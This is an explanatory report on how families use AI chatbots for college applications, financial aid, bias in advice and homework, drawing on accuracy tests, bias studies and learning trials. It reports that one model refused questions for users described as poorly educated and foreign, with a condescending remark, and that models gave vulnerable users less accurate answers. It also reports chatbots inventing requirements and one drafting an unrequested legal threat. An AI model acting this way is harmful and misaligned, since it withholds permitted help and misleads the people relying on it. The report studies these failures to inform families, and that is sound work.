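Nearly any family on $54,000 would get a grant, but the amount could differ tenfold. The couple with two children qualify for the full grant, with an income only $600 below the limit. The couple with one child would also get it if they lived in Alaska, where the guideline is higher. The word "earn" is ambiguous too. The test uses adjusted gross income (income before tax minus certain deductions) from the 2024 tax return, so a parent who types in this year's salary is giving the chatbot the wrong number.

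The limits also change every year. If the same percentages apply to the 2025 guideline, the limit for the couple with two children will be about $56,260 for 2027–28. A chatbot using the older table would then wrongly tell such a family with an income of $55,000 that it doesn't qualify for the full grant.

### What the accuracy tests measured

*Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* (Daitx and Amar, 2025) is the most detailed test of advice to applicants. Daitx and Amar work for ApplyBoard, a company that helps students apply to study abroad, and they drew the questions from its advising work. They gave 14 model versions the same questions and reference documents, then used automated scoring to check whether the answers stayed within those documents.

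| Model | Faithfulness to the documents (higher is better) | Relevance (higher is better) | Unsupported or contradictory statements (lower is better) | Overall hallucination score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
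| GPT-OSS 20b | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

For most models, the figure in the last column is close to the average of three shortfalls. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, falls 0.26 short of perfect faithfulness and 0.31 short of perfect relevance, and its score for unsupported statements is 0.13, which averages 0.23. Much of that score reflects rambling, so the column's range of 23% to 37% doesn't mean that this share of answers was fabricated.

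The faithfulness column is more useful to a family. The typical failure was adding a plausible requirement that was not in the documents. A student who asks which papers she needs for a study permit might get the right list plus travel insurance, and pay for a policy nobody requires. Worse, she might decide not to apply because of an invented entry requirement. Longer reasoning sometimes increased these additions because it led the model into neighbouring topics.

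The study treated ApplyBoard's own material as the truth, and the paper doesn't report how many questions were used. The models were also given the right documents, which a family's chatbot may not have. The newest models with published scores, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, have since been replaced.

Planning a degree is a stricter test, because a course either satisfies the rules or doesn't. Lugones, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, built a system in which the language model does almost none of the rule-checking. A database first removes courses the student has taken or can't use. A separate program then checks prerequisites, credit limits and which term each course runs in. The model only writes up the remaining courses, and if information is missing, it is instructed to give a fixed reply saying so.

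The researchers tested Aurora and the same model working alone on 20 questions involving simulated students in four programmes, and compared the answers with those of two senior students acting as advisers. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, Aurora scored 0.93 and the model alone scored 0.68. Precision (the share of suggested courses that were right) and recall (the share of right courses that were suggested) averaged 0.81 to 0.83 for Aurora. Both were near zero for the model alone, which often proposed courses that were ineligible or didn't exist.

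That comparison favours Aurora. The model used alone, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was small and had no course catalogue, so it could hardly have known the right course codes. A large 2026 chatbot with the catalogue attached would be a fairer comparison, but the study didn't include one. Still, the design suggests that families should give a chatbot the college's catalogue and the student's transcript, which removes one of the main reasons for invented courses.

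Local school rules cause similar trouble. In 2026 the legal charity Georgia Appleseed put four questions about suspension, enrolment and special education to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The chatbots did well on federal law and plain language but rarely cited Georgia's own rules, according to the charity's report, *We Tested the AI Chatbots Georgia Parents Are Already Using*. Five of the 12 answers, including three from ChatGPT, were flagged as potentially harmful by at least one of three raters. One chatbot concluded that a suspended boy probably had a disability, though his mother had never asked for an assessment, and drafted a letter threatening legal action. The test was very small, and one of the raters was an AI model.

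Most published tests of newer models cover related questions rather than accuracy on costs, deadlines and entry rules. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Expanding the CareerNet Benchmark* scored answers to career questions for completeness and coherence. Claude Fable beat every other model, including GPT-5.2, but neither measure shows whether a model would get a fee or a grant limit right. Electronic Specifier's *When AI talks student debt* describes a test in which chatbots reported America's new student-loan law accurately but played down the risks to borrowers. The College Investor, a personal-finance website, asked five chatbots for the best student loan and found that they often left out borrowing limits. Newer systems may therefore mislead more by leaving facts out than by making them up, which is harder for a family to notice.

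### Where answers about colleges come from

When a chatbot searches the web, its answer depends on which pages it finds. The College Investor describes an audit of more than 2,100 citations in AI search answers, in which 29% were Reddit threads, Facebook posts and other forums without editors, and only 30% were high quality. The website also tested Google's AI answers to about 100 money questions, including some on student aid, and found 43% wrong or misleading in 2024 and 37% in 2025. One answer named a lender "Sally May", presumably a mistake for the real company Sallie Mae. The College Investor competes with those answers for readers, so it has a reason to look hard for mistakes.

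A chatbot may also start its search from a shortlist. Mohanadasan (2026), in *ChatGPT Already Knows Who It'll Recommend Before It Searches*, read 60 conversations and found that ChatGPT wrote brand names into its search queries before it had fetched any pages. If it treats colleges the same way, a student who asks for good marine biology courses may get links about colleges that were already prominent in its training data. The links would make the list look researched, even though the model had partly chosen it before searching.

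Colleges now compete for mentions in chatbots' answers. Times Higher Education's *AI visibility key as students turn to ChatGPT for college searches* (2026) reports that college leaders are looking for ways to get chatbots to include their institutions. Marketers call this work generative engine optimisation (GEO). *GEO Playbook for Higher Education* (2026), from the public relations trade site Everything-PR, offers universities seven things to work on and a 120-day programme. OpenAI has added to the pressure with a college planner in ChatGPT for Teens. The planner tracks deadlines, aid steps, scholarships and fee waivers, according to Revell's *OpenAI launches college planner in ChatGPT for Teens to track applications* (2026). Digital Matters' *ChatGPT College Planner* (2026) advises admissions teams to check their own websites before the planner arrives.

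Some of this effort helps applicants, because a page that gives next year's fee and deadline in plain text is easier for both chatbots and parents to use. But a college can also become more visible in chatbots' answers without becoming better, and a family can't tell from the answer whether that has happened. A recommendation is a reason to look at a college, but families need other evidence to choose it.

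### Chatbots that colleges run themselves

Many colleges have their own chatbots. Unlike ChatGPT, the older ones match a student's question to a library of answers that staff have approved, so they can't make up a deadline, but they can give one that is out of date.

The best-known trial took place at Georgia State University, where some students who had accepted a place never arrived in autumn because they hadn't finished the paperwork. In Page and Gehlbach (2017), *How an Artificially Intelligent Virtual Assistant Helps Students Navigate the Road to College*, the chatbot texted students over the summer about the tasks each still had to do. Students assigned to receive the messages completed more of them and were 3.3 percentage points more likely to enrol on time. Earlier programmes had achieved similar gains, but with far more work for staff.

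Mata, Russell and Page (2026), in *Scaling student support with conversational artificial intelligence*, followed 8,708 students at California State University, Northridge, for four years. About half received texts from a chatbot, which sent an average of 78 sets of messages a year across the university. If the software couldn't match a student's question to an approved answer, a staff member replied, and the new answer was added to the library of approved answers.

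The texts worked well as reminders. In July 2018, the university texted students in the chatbot group who had not yet registered for classes. By mid-August, about 66% of them had registered, compared with 32% of similar students in the comparison group. A month later, nearly everyone in both groups had registered, so the reminders mostly led students to register earlier.

Four years of messages had no detectable effect on whether students stayed enrolled, how many credits they earned, their grades or their chance of graduating on time. In the comparison group, 19% graduated within four years, and the trial was large enough to rule out a gain of more than about two percentage points. This doesn't contradict the Georgia State result, because the trial covered only students who had started their first term and so couldn't measure how many the chatbot had brought to campus.

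Even approved answers can be wrong. In March 2026, journalists tested several community college chatbots for The Markup's *California colleges spend millions on faulty AI systems*. The chatbots answered common questions well but specific ones badly. East Los Angeles College's chatbot named a president who had left the post the year before, and gave the wrong opening hours for the financial aid office. When the reporters asked in Spanish whether a student needs a Social Security number to enrol, it directed them to an office where students update the number. When they asked in English, it gave an answer about financial aid instead. At Fresno City College, the chatbot told a student about the free food pantry only when she mistyped her question, and the reporters got the same result with the same typo.

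Upkeep probably explains much of the difference from Northridge, where staff dealt with unanswered questions as they came in. Staff in the Los Angeles district reviewed their library once or twice a year. Santa Monica College, which had switched to a ChatGPT-based system that reads its regularly updated website, did better in the journalists' tests. The system cost $57,000 a year for about 4,000 conversations a month, or a little over a dollar each. The journalists didn't publish scores or name the version of ChatGPT. The Los Angeles district was also planning to switch to a system that reads websites, so the district's results may already be out of date.

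### A checking procedure

Each claim in a long answer needs checking separately. Suppose an answer contains 12 factual claims, each with a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 12 are right is 0.95¹², or about 54%, so nearly half of such answers would contain at least one mistake.

The family should start by splitting the answer into separate claims, and then ask what would happen if each one were wrong. Imagine that a chatbot has told a student about a nursing course:

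| Claim | Cost of an error | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| You will get a Pell Grant of $7,395 | The family may budget for up to $7,395 that never comes | The estimator on StudentAid.gov, then the college's written aid offer |
| You must send the FAFSA by 1 March | The student may lose state or college aid | The state's and the college's aid pages |
| Tuition is $11,400 | The budget may be wrong for four years | The college's fees page for the year of entry |
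| You need chemistry | She may be rejected, or give up on a course she could enter | The course's admissions page |
| The campus is friendly | Very little | A visit |

Only the first four need an official source. The student should open the page herself, because a chatbot's link may lead to last year's rules or to a page that doesn't support the claim. She should also check that the page applies to her year of entry and to applicants like her. If the page is unclear, she can email the office responsible and keep the reply. NASFAA's *Use of AI in FAOs Survey Report* found that 54% of the financial aid administrators surveyed had also used AI for aid work in the previous six months. But an officer can look at her file, and the college can trace and correct a mistake. An Indonesian student at Santa Monica told The Markup that he would still rely on a person or an email for anything affecting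 his visa.

For the remaining claims, she can ask again in a new conversation and in different words. "What could stop a family like ours from getting the full grant?" makes the chatbot look for exceptions, while "So I'll get the full grant, right?" invites it to agree. She can also ask which facts about the family would change the answer, in case she forgot to mention one. If the answers disagree, the claim should go on the list to check officially, but matching answers can still be wrong.

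## Whether different children get different advice

A family can check every fee and deadline in a chatbot's answer, but it sees only its own answer, so it can't tell whether another child with the same marks would have got different advice. Researchers test this by asking a chatbot the same question on behalf of many invented children.

### One description, many labels

These studies use vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented people. A researcher sends a model a description of "a student" as the control, then sends it again with only the label changed, to "a low-income student" or "an affluent student". Because answers vary from run to run, researchers repeat the comparison with many descriptions and average the results. Any consistent difference between the answers must then come from the label.

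In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) applied the method to ten situations in American schools, including college advice, placement in advanced classes and disciplinary referrals. They wrote ten descriptions of each situation at each of nine levels of detail, and asked three questions about every description, once without a label and once under each of 14 labels covering race and gender, family income or class, and immigrant background. This produced 40,500 answers from each of six models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5-nano, DeepSeek Chat v3.2, DeepSeek Reasoner v3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini Flash 3.5), or 243,000 in total.

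The instructions told each model to act as a school counsellor with 15 years' experience and to reply with a single letter from A to D. The researchers converted the letters into scores from 1 to 4. At the lowest level of detail, the description gave the label and the decision to be made, and nothing about the student's work. These are some of the differences from the control at that level:

| Situation | Label | Difference from the control |
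|---|---|---|
| Graduation planning | Low-income | −0.59 |
| | Affluent | +0.39 |
| College counselling | Low-income | −0.42 |
| | Affluent | +0.47 |
| | African American female | +0.37 |
| | Asian female | +0.36 |
| Choosing pupils for gifted programmes | Immigrant | −0.34 |
| Meeting with parents | Asian female | +0.51 |

In graduation planning, the gap between low-income and affluent students was 0.98 points (0.59 + 0.39) on a scale of 1 to 4, or about a third of the distance from the worst answer to the best.

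Some of that gap may reflect accurate forecasting. Two of the three questions on graduation planning ask what will probably happen to the student, and children from richer families do more often end up in professional jobs. But a forecast based on her parents' income does not give a student advice about herself. The gap was also almost as wide (0.89) in the college counselling score, which includes a recommendation ranging from going straight into work to applying to a good university.

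Most comparisons showed no clear difference. The researchers combined the six models' answers for the six situations where the three questions gave consistent results. Of the resulting 756 combinations of situation, level of detail and label, 111 (14.7%) differed significantly from the control. Each combination had only 180 answers, so the study could easily have missed small biases in the rest.

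The differences also did not always hurt disadvantaged students. When the description was vague and unflattering ("sometimes disengaged", for instance), the models rated nearly every labelled group above the unlabelled student, with African American girls scoring 0.50 higher in graduation planning. The researchers suspect that training to avoid prejudice has overcorrected in some situations.

### Why detail helps, and where it doesn't

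The average difference from the control, ignoring direction, was 0.19 points with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete facts such as grades and attendance. The drop was largest for labels about income and class, from 0.31 with the label alone to 0.08 with average grades. Without facts about a student, a model seems to rely on associations with the label from its training data.

Chance would account for part of the remaining 0.07. If the answers had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, two sets of 180 answers from an unbiased model would still differ by about 0.04 on average. The true improvement may therefore be greater than the threefold reduction between the two averages.

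Giving models more detail about a student did not always remove the bias. DeepSeek Reasoner still rated labelled students 0.29 above the control when given average grades. Detail reversed the bias when models judged whether a student's troubles came from lack of effort or from outside circumstances. Models given a vague, positive description blamed lack of effort more for immigrant students than for the control (−0.25), while models given average grades were more sympathetic to immigrant students (+0.30).

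Bias also varied by model. GPT-5.2 was the least biased, with a significant overall difference for only one of the 14 labels, "working-class". Grok 4.1 Fast showed the widest split between rich and poor. Newer versions have since replaced some of these models, so the ranking is a poor guide to choosing a chatbot today, but it shows that developers can reduce the problem.

The set-up also differs from how families use chatbots. The models had to choose a lettered option, whereas a real chatbot would write several paragraphs and might ask for the student's grades first. They were judging a child on a school's behalf instead of answering the child's own question, and all the vignettes were American. Few teenagers would describe themselves to a chatbot as "a working-class student".

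Children still give clues to their background through spelling, dialect or the name of a neighbourhood. *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations* (2026) tested models from the Mistral, gpt-oss and Llama families by requesting restaurant and product recommendations in different dialects of English. The wording changed the recommendations, most of all in the Llama 3.1 models. The study did not test educational advice, but the result suggests that leaving out an explicit label does not fully hide who is asking.

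### Which universities the models suggest

*Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested the advice language models gave to 360 invented students, one for each combination of 40 nationalities, three genders and three levels of family wealth. Each student asked for three master's programmes with a good chance of acceptance. Between 52% and 80% of the suggestions, depending on the model, were in the United States or Britain. The models steered women towards social sciences, men towards engineering and computing, and transgender students towards gender studies and social work. They also suggested more prestigious universities to richer students.

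The basic request gave no grades or subject, so the models had only the labels to go on. Bias in the counselling study was greatest under this same condition. The models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, also have far fewer parameters than those behind the main consumer chatbots. The percentages probably don't apply to those chatbots, but the tendency to favour famous English-speaking universities may, because so much of the text on the web is about these universities.

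Fair advice is also hard to define. Shailya and colleagues gave each suggestion an accessibility score that fell with the distance between the capitals of the student's country and the university's, and fell much faster for poorer students. London is about 6,700 km from Delhi, so a London university scores 0.51 for a rich Indian student and about 0.001 for a poor one. A model could raise its score by recommending universities near home to poor students, even if a scholarship would have paid for London. Adamczyk and colleagues would count lower ambitions for poor students as bias. A family short of money needs advice that considers cost without assuming that the student could only go to a cheaper university.

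### When the models favour poorer students

The direction of bias can also change with the task. In *‘Rich Dad, Poor Lad’*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues had four small open models (Qwen 2, Mistral v0.3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1) act as admissions officers for 60 American colleges. The models read 30,000 invented applicant profiles, built to match real patterns in grades and income, and replied "admit" or "reject".

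Llama rejected nearly everyone. The other three models favoured applicants who were poor or the first in their family to go to college, even at the same level of achievement. First-generation status multiplied the odds of admission by 1.9 to 10.3, depending on the model and the instructions. (Doubling the odds would turn a 20% chance into 33%.) Moving up a fifth of the academic ranking multiplied the odds by less than three, so for Mistral and Qwen, first-generation status had a larger effect.

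Nghiem and colleagues warn against concluding that language models promote equality, since the models also rejected strong applicants because they had not faced hardship. Writing about admissions often presents hardship as a reason to admit someone, while writing about careers links poverty with low-paid work. The models may be reproducing both patterns. A student who mentions a disadvantaged background may therefore get advice that is too pessimistic about her career and too optimistic about her chances of admission.

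### The same subject for everyone

Advice can also be too similar. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, for the five best fields, skills or subjects to study. AI appeared in 271 of the 275 lists (98.55%) and usually came first.

That figure looks worse than it is because of the questions asked. They all asked for the best or most promising options "right now" or something similar, which raises the rate, and none of them described a student. In 2026, a list of promising skills without AI on it would be odd. Trabelsi and colleagues therefore call the result prominence and use "bias" only for estimates they could check against records.

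Those estimates were too favourable to AI as well. The models estimated salaries for jobs listed in American visa applications, and their estimates were too high by 11.0% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched jobs outside AI. When the researchers changed only the job title to an AI one, the predicted salary rose by 10.2%, although the real AI jobs paid 2.7% more than their matches. A student relying on these predictions would expect an AI career to pay about $10,200 more than a $100,000 job outside AI, while the records support a difference of about $2,700. All 11 models' estimates were skewed in the same direction, so checking official salary data would have exposed the error, but asking a second chatbot would not.

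The models had no web search and little or no extended reasoning, so a chatbot that looks up salaries may do better.

### Less accurate answers for some users

The quality of the information can also depend on who is asking. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, added a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions. All three models tested were less accurate on the misconception questions when the biography described someone with little education or weak English. The drops were smaller on the science questions, and GPT-4's was too small to distinguish from chance.

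Claude 3 Opus refused to answer almost 11% of questions when a biography described the user as poorly educated and foreign, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It answered the same questions for other users. In one refusal, it wrote that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that part of the cause is how people score sample answers during training, which probably also encourages sycophancy. If less knowledgeable raters approve of wrong answers, a model may learn to give wrong answers to users like them.

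An MIT News article publicising the work in February 2026 refers to "leading AI models", but GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B all date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers also concede that the biographies were caricatures. The experiment shows that a model can withhold information it would otherwise give because of who seems to be asking. It doesn't show how often this happens to parents using current chatbots. All the questions were in English, so it also doesn't show whether a parent with a different first language would get better answers by writing in that language.

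### Teachers, counsellors and search engines

Families who distrust a chatbot for these reasons usually turn to a person or a search engine, and neither is neutral. Harvard Kennedy School's *Do School Counselors Exhibit Bias in Recommending Students for Advanced Coursework?* summarises a vignette experiment that Dania Francis, Angela de Oliveira and Carey Dimmitt published in 2019. They showed student profiles that differed only in the name to 152 people with experience of high-school counselling. Participants were 20 percentage points less likely to recommend a strong student for advanced calculus when the name suggested a Black girl than when the profile had no name. The participants were volunteers at one conference, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

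Counsellors' advice also varied with students' class in a survey of 1,700 counsellors by Frank Linnehan and colleagues, reported in 2005 by Diverse, an American magazine about higher education. Counsellors were more likely to recommend two-year community colleges to poorer students than to richer ones with the same academic record. They also recommended four-year colleges more strongly to Black students than to white ones, much as the models in the 2026 study rated African American girls above the control. Only about one in twelve of the counsellors who received the survey replied.

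The closest human parallel to the effect of detail is an experiment with 1,549 teachers that David Quinn describes in Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*. The teachers all marked the same piece of writing by a seven- or eight-year-old, except that the child's brother was called Dashawn in one version and Connor in the other. On a vague scale from "far below grade level" to "far above", 35% of teachers put Connor's brother at grade level or higher, against about 30% for Dashawn's. When the same teachers used a rubric that described what each mark required, about 37% gave a good mark to each child. The gap may have closed partly because the rubric always came second and had fewer points on its scale. The rubric gave teachers more precise criteria, while the models had more precise facts about the student, and a family can give a chatbot both.

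None of these experiments gave counsellors and chatbots the same descriptions, so they cannot show which is more biased. A popular chatbot can repeat the same bias to millions of students, however, while a biased counsellor affects one school.

Search engines can vary their results without a label describing the child, because they already have a rough location. According to Washington Monthly, the sociologists Lincoln Quillian and Carson Phillips collected Google's results for college searches from nearly every American postcode area in the winter of 2023–24. Colleges with poor outcomes, judged by measures such as graduation rates and graduates' earnings, made up 30% of results where household income was $50,000 and under 10% where it was above $150,000. The pattern was similar in 2025, after Google had added AI summaries. Google replied that it shows locally relevant results and does not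 adjust them for inferred income. Location explained 40% to 80% of the pattern. Showing nearby colleges is useful to a student who has to live at home, but much less useful to a strong student in a poor area who could get a large grant from a selective college further away.

### What to tell a chatbot, and what it costs

A parent who writes "we're a working-class family, what should my son do after school?" tells the chatbot little beyond the family's class. A better question would give his grades by subject, what he does outside school, the most the family can pay each year and how far he is willing to move. "At most $9,000 a year" is more useful than "low-income" because the chatbot can compare it with a price. The parent can also ask for courses ranked by criteria such as graduation rate and cost after grants.

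Some background details belong in the conversation because financial aid rules depend on them. Family income affects grants, and some scholarships are only for students whose parents did not go to college. The family can ask about money in one conversation and about suitable courses in another, and leave the background details out of the second.

It can also run a small vignette test of its own. Suppose a student asks for college suggestions in five new conversations that mention her background and five that don't, and community colleges come up in four of the first set and none of the second. If her background made no difference, all four would fall in the same set only about one time in 20. A difference of one or two answers could easily be chance.

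Giving a chatbot all this detail reduces a child's privacy. A school record can include absences, punishments and health problems, and a child cannot take it back once a parent has uploaded it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues warned that the notes a chatbot keeps between conversations could lead to worse answers for people whom models already treat badly, long after they have forgotten what they typed.

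But the descriptions that reduced bias in the counselling study were short. A typical one gave a grade average of 2.8, 88% attendance, no disciplinary problems, one activity and a line on what teachers thought of the student, with no name, school or date of birth. A family can switch off the chatbot's memory, then type that much in two sentences instead of uploading a transcript.

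## Doing homework with a general chatbot

Families ask a chatbot about a fee or a course because they want the answer, whereas teachers already know the answers to homework questions and set them so that students will do the work of finding those answers. More than half of American teenagers have used a chatbot for schoolwork, and the effect on their learning depends largely on how much of that work they still do themselves.

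### What practice does, and what a finished answer removes

In a typical maths question for a thirteen-year-old, a coat costs £48 after a 20% reduction and the student has to find the original price. She needs to notice that the 20% refers to the original price, work out that £48 is 80% of it, and divide 48 by 0.8 to get £60. Many students add 20% to £48 instead and get £57.60. If she makes that mistake and checks it, she finds that 20% off £57.60 leaves £46.08, and she learns something about percentages that she might have missed by reading the correct solution.

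When a student works out a percentages problem herself, remembering the method fixes it in her memory better than rereading it would. Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke showed this in 2006, in experiments where taking a test on material improved students' long-term memory of it. She also practises choosing a method, which she will have to do in an exam. When she gets stuck, she finds out what she doesn't understand while she can still ask about it. Next month's topic will be easier too, because she won't have to think about how percentages work.

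If she photographs the question and copies the chatbot's answer, she doesn't have to remember methods, choose one or make her own mistakes. If she reads the solution, it will probably seem obvious, but following a method is much easier than finding one. Her homework mark goes up because a current chatbot rarely gets such a question wrong, but in the exam she has to do alone something she has never practised. Homework marks used to be a fair guide to exam marks because both depended on what the student knew, which isn't true of copied homework.

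A student who copies a chatbot's answer may not notice that she has lost practice. Louis Deslauriers and colleagues found in 2019 that students tend to take the extra effort of active learning as a sign that they are learning less. A student who tries the question first and then asks the chatbot why her answer is wrong keeps most of the practice, though it will feel slower and harder than copying.

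### Two chatbots in Turkish schools

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a scientific journal in 2025) describes a 2023 trial of two kinds of chatbot with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. The researchers randomly divided the students into three groups for maths practice. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one group had an open chatbot much like ChatGPT, and another had a version that used teachers' input to give hints instead of answers. The third group used textbooks and other traditional materials. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

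KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the main results, which the last column turns into an invented example:

| Group | Practice score against no chatbot | Unaided exam score against no chatbot | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | | | 10 problems solved, exam mark 60 |
| Open chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower | 15 problems solved, exam mark 50 |
| Hint-giving chatbot | 127% higher | About the same | 23 problems solved, exam mark 60 |

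The open chatbot harmed students' learning, as the account of practice predicts. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used it as a "crutch". The hint-giving version largely prevented the harm, but its users solved more than twice as many practice problems as students with a textbook and did no better in the exam. In both chatbot groups, the extra practice marks reflected the chatbot's help, not what the students had learned.

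*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a loss of 0.19 SD for students who used the open chatbot. That would move a student from the middle of a class of 100 to about 42nd from the bottom, a modest but real drop for so little use. The sessions lasted 90 minutes, and the researchers had preloaded the open chatbot with the practice questions, which made copying unusually easy. The trial therefore shows what can happen in maths in the short run, but not what a year of ordinary use does.

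### Thirty months in a Chinese county

The longest study of ordinary use is *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026). It used 30 months of school records, beginning in September 2022, for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 (roughly ages 12 to 18) in a county of more than a million people in central China. In June 2025 the local education bureau asked these students when they had started using AI. Almost none had used it in 2022, but about 80% had by the time of the survey. The most popular tools were Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

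Students collected and submitted their homework on a digital platform, so the researchers could see how long each assignment took. They used difference-in-differences to compare students who started using AI with students who never did. The percentages in the table are shares of the average score among students who weren't yet using AI.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of AI | Time since starting |
|---|---|---|
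| Homework scores | 18% higher | 6 to 10 months |
| Time per assignment | Down from 64 to about 45 minutes | 6 to 10 months |
| Monthly closed-book exams, all subjects | 20% lower | 6 to 10 months |
| High-school entrance exam | 24% lower | 2 years or more |
| University entrance exam (gaokao) | 18% lower | 2 years or more |

The exam losses were small in the first month and grew for about six months. During that time, students were learning how to get answers out of the tools and falling behind on more and more of the course. Entrance exams cover several years of material, so the full effect on those scores took longer to appear. A student who began using AI in January 2025 had already learned most of what that June's exam covered.

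Losses were largest in social sciences such as politics and geography (27%), followed by maths and science (22%), English (17%) and Chinese (9%). Younger students lost more than older ones (24% against 17%). Students in the top third by marks before AI lost 24%, while those in the bottom third lost 16%. Boys lost slightly more than girls, mainly because they reported more hours of use.

Homework times may explain the losses. Students without AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, 81% took less than that. These students scored very high on homework and very low on exams, and the researchers concluded that they were having the AI do the work. Users who still spent 50 to 65 minutes did about as well as non-users on exams and better on homework.

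*The Economist* took this last result as a sign that AI can help students who use it intelligently. The essay *The 50 Percent Problem* disputes that because these students gained nothing in exams. Its author also learned from Strömberg that only 20 AI users had ever spent 75 minutes or more on an assignment, and each did so in only one month. However, the essay's headline overstates how many students handed over their homework completely. It gives the figure as half of all students, but it is half of established AI users, or at most about 40% of the county's students.

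### How far to trust the Chinese figures

The 20% drop in monthly exam scores amounts to 1.4 standard deviations (SD), which would move a student from the middle of a class of 100 to about 8th from the bottom. *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, a World Bank article by the economist Gabriel Demombynes, compares this drop with a gain of 0.31 SD from a leading trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria.

The Chinese students' 20% fall was 1.4 SD, while the Turkish students' 17% fall was only 0.19 SD, because scores were much more tightly bunched in the Chinese study. One SD works out at about 14% of the average score there, compared with nearly 90% for the Turkish exam. Strömberg and colleagues explain that they averaged each student's marks over seven to nine subjects, so a good mark in one subject offsets a bad one in another, and the spread is about half that of a single subject. For maths alone, the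 fall was 22%, or 0.84 SD, which is still more than four times the Turkish students' 0.19 SD.

The halving is puzzling. An average over nine subjects has half the spread of one subject only if the correlation between marks in different subjects is about 0.16, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Students who are good at physics are usually good at maths too, so averaging should reduce the spread by much less than half. The effect in standard deviations is therefore less reliable than the effect in percentages.

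Demombynes raises a different problem. Many Chinese children have parents who leave to work in distant cities, and their marks often suffer. If some of them started using AI at the same time, the researchers would have mistaken the effect of a parent leaving for an effect of AI. The researchers reply that only five students who weren't using AI saw their marks fall by more than 20% over six months. Family shocks therefore can't be the whole explanation, and Demombynes thinks they played a very minor part, if any.

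The method also assumes that, without AI, the scores of users and non-users would have kept moving together. They did so before the users started, when future users' exam scores were within about 0.2% of those of students who never used AI. But a student who loses interest in school one month and lets a chatbot do her homework from then on would also have a normal record up to that point. Students who reported using AI for five or more hours a week lost 30%, compared with 5% for those who reported under an hour. This could be because AI causes the losses or because bored students use AI more.

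Students reported from memory when they had started using AI. Teachers told them to check when they had registered with each tool, but the researchers couldn't confirm that they did. If the reported dates were too late, marks would have started falling before them, which the study didn't find. Dates that were too early would only make the decline look slower. But some students may have worked out their starting date from when their marks dropped, which would make the decline appear to begin exactly at the reported date, as it does in the study. Other students may have hidden their AI use because their teachers sent out the survey. Counting them as non-users would make the estimated harm too small.

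The entrance-exam figures are weaker evidence than the monthly ones because the researchers saw those scores only once or twice per student and couldn't check the earlier trend. The falls of 18% and 24% also come from students who had started using AI by mid-2023, when few students were using it. Averaged over all users, the loss in each exam was about 7%.

Shorter homework cut students' total study time by only 5 to 6%, which also seems too little to explain so much harm. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework teaches more per hour than other study, that the same students probably copied smaller weekday tasks too, and that they then got less out of lessons. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't measure them.

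None of these doubts easily explains the whole result, so AI probably did lower these students' exam scores, though by how much is uncertain. Scores fell 23% on exams that every school in the county took on the same day, so teachers changing their own tests can't account for that drop. The harm may be shrinking. Among students with exactly five months of AI use, the loss fell from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025, perhaps because students and teachers had adapted.

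### American records of maths practice

A US study that used a different method had similar results. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) examined ALEKS, an online maths programme owned by the publisher McGraw Hill, where several of the researchers work. The study compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving points on an interactive graph. Anything that affects maths learning in general, such as the pandemic, should affect both kinds about equally.

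After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, students spent less and less time on word problems compared with graph problems. Over nearly three years, the drop reached 31% in high school, 27% in college and 9% in middle school. Ten-year-olds showed no change. The drop disappeared when college students took placement tests under supervision, so they hadn't simply become faster at word problems.

The researchers then looked at 6,698 answers that college students gave under supervision to randomly chosen review questions. The odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students would otherwise have got 60% right, they would now get about 53% right, with a margin of error from 46% to just under 60%. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

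The records don't identify which students used a chatbot, so the change is measured across all students, including those who never used AI. The loss among those who copied could therefore be larger. Newer chatbots can also read graphs from a screenshot, so the difference between the two kinds of problem would be smaller than the true effect.

### A trial in which AI helped

Contractor and Reyes got the opposite result at Middlebury College, a selective college in Vermont. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words. Half could use AI, and most of those used ChatGPT. Everyone then took a short test without AI. About a week later, they took a longer test and wrote another essay, also without AI.

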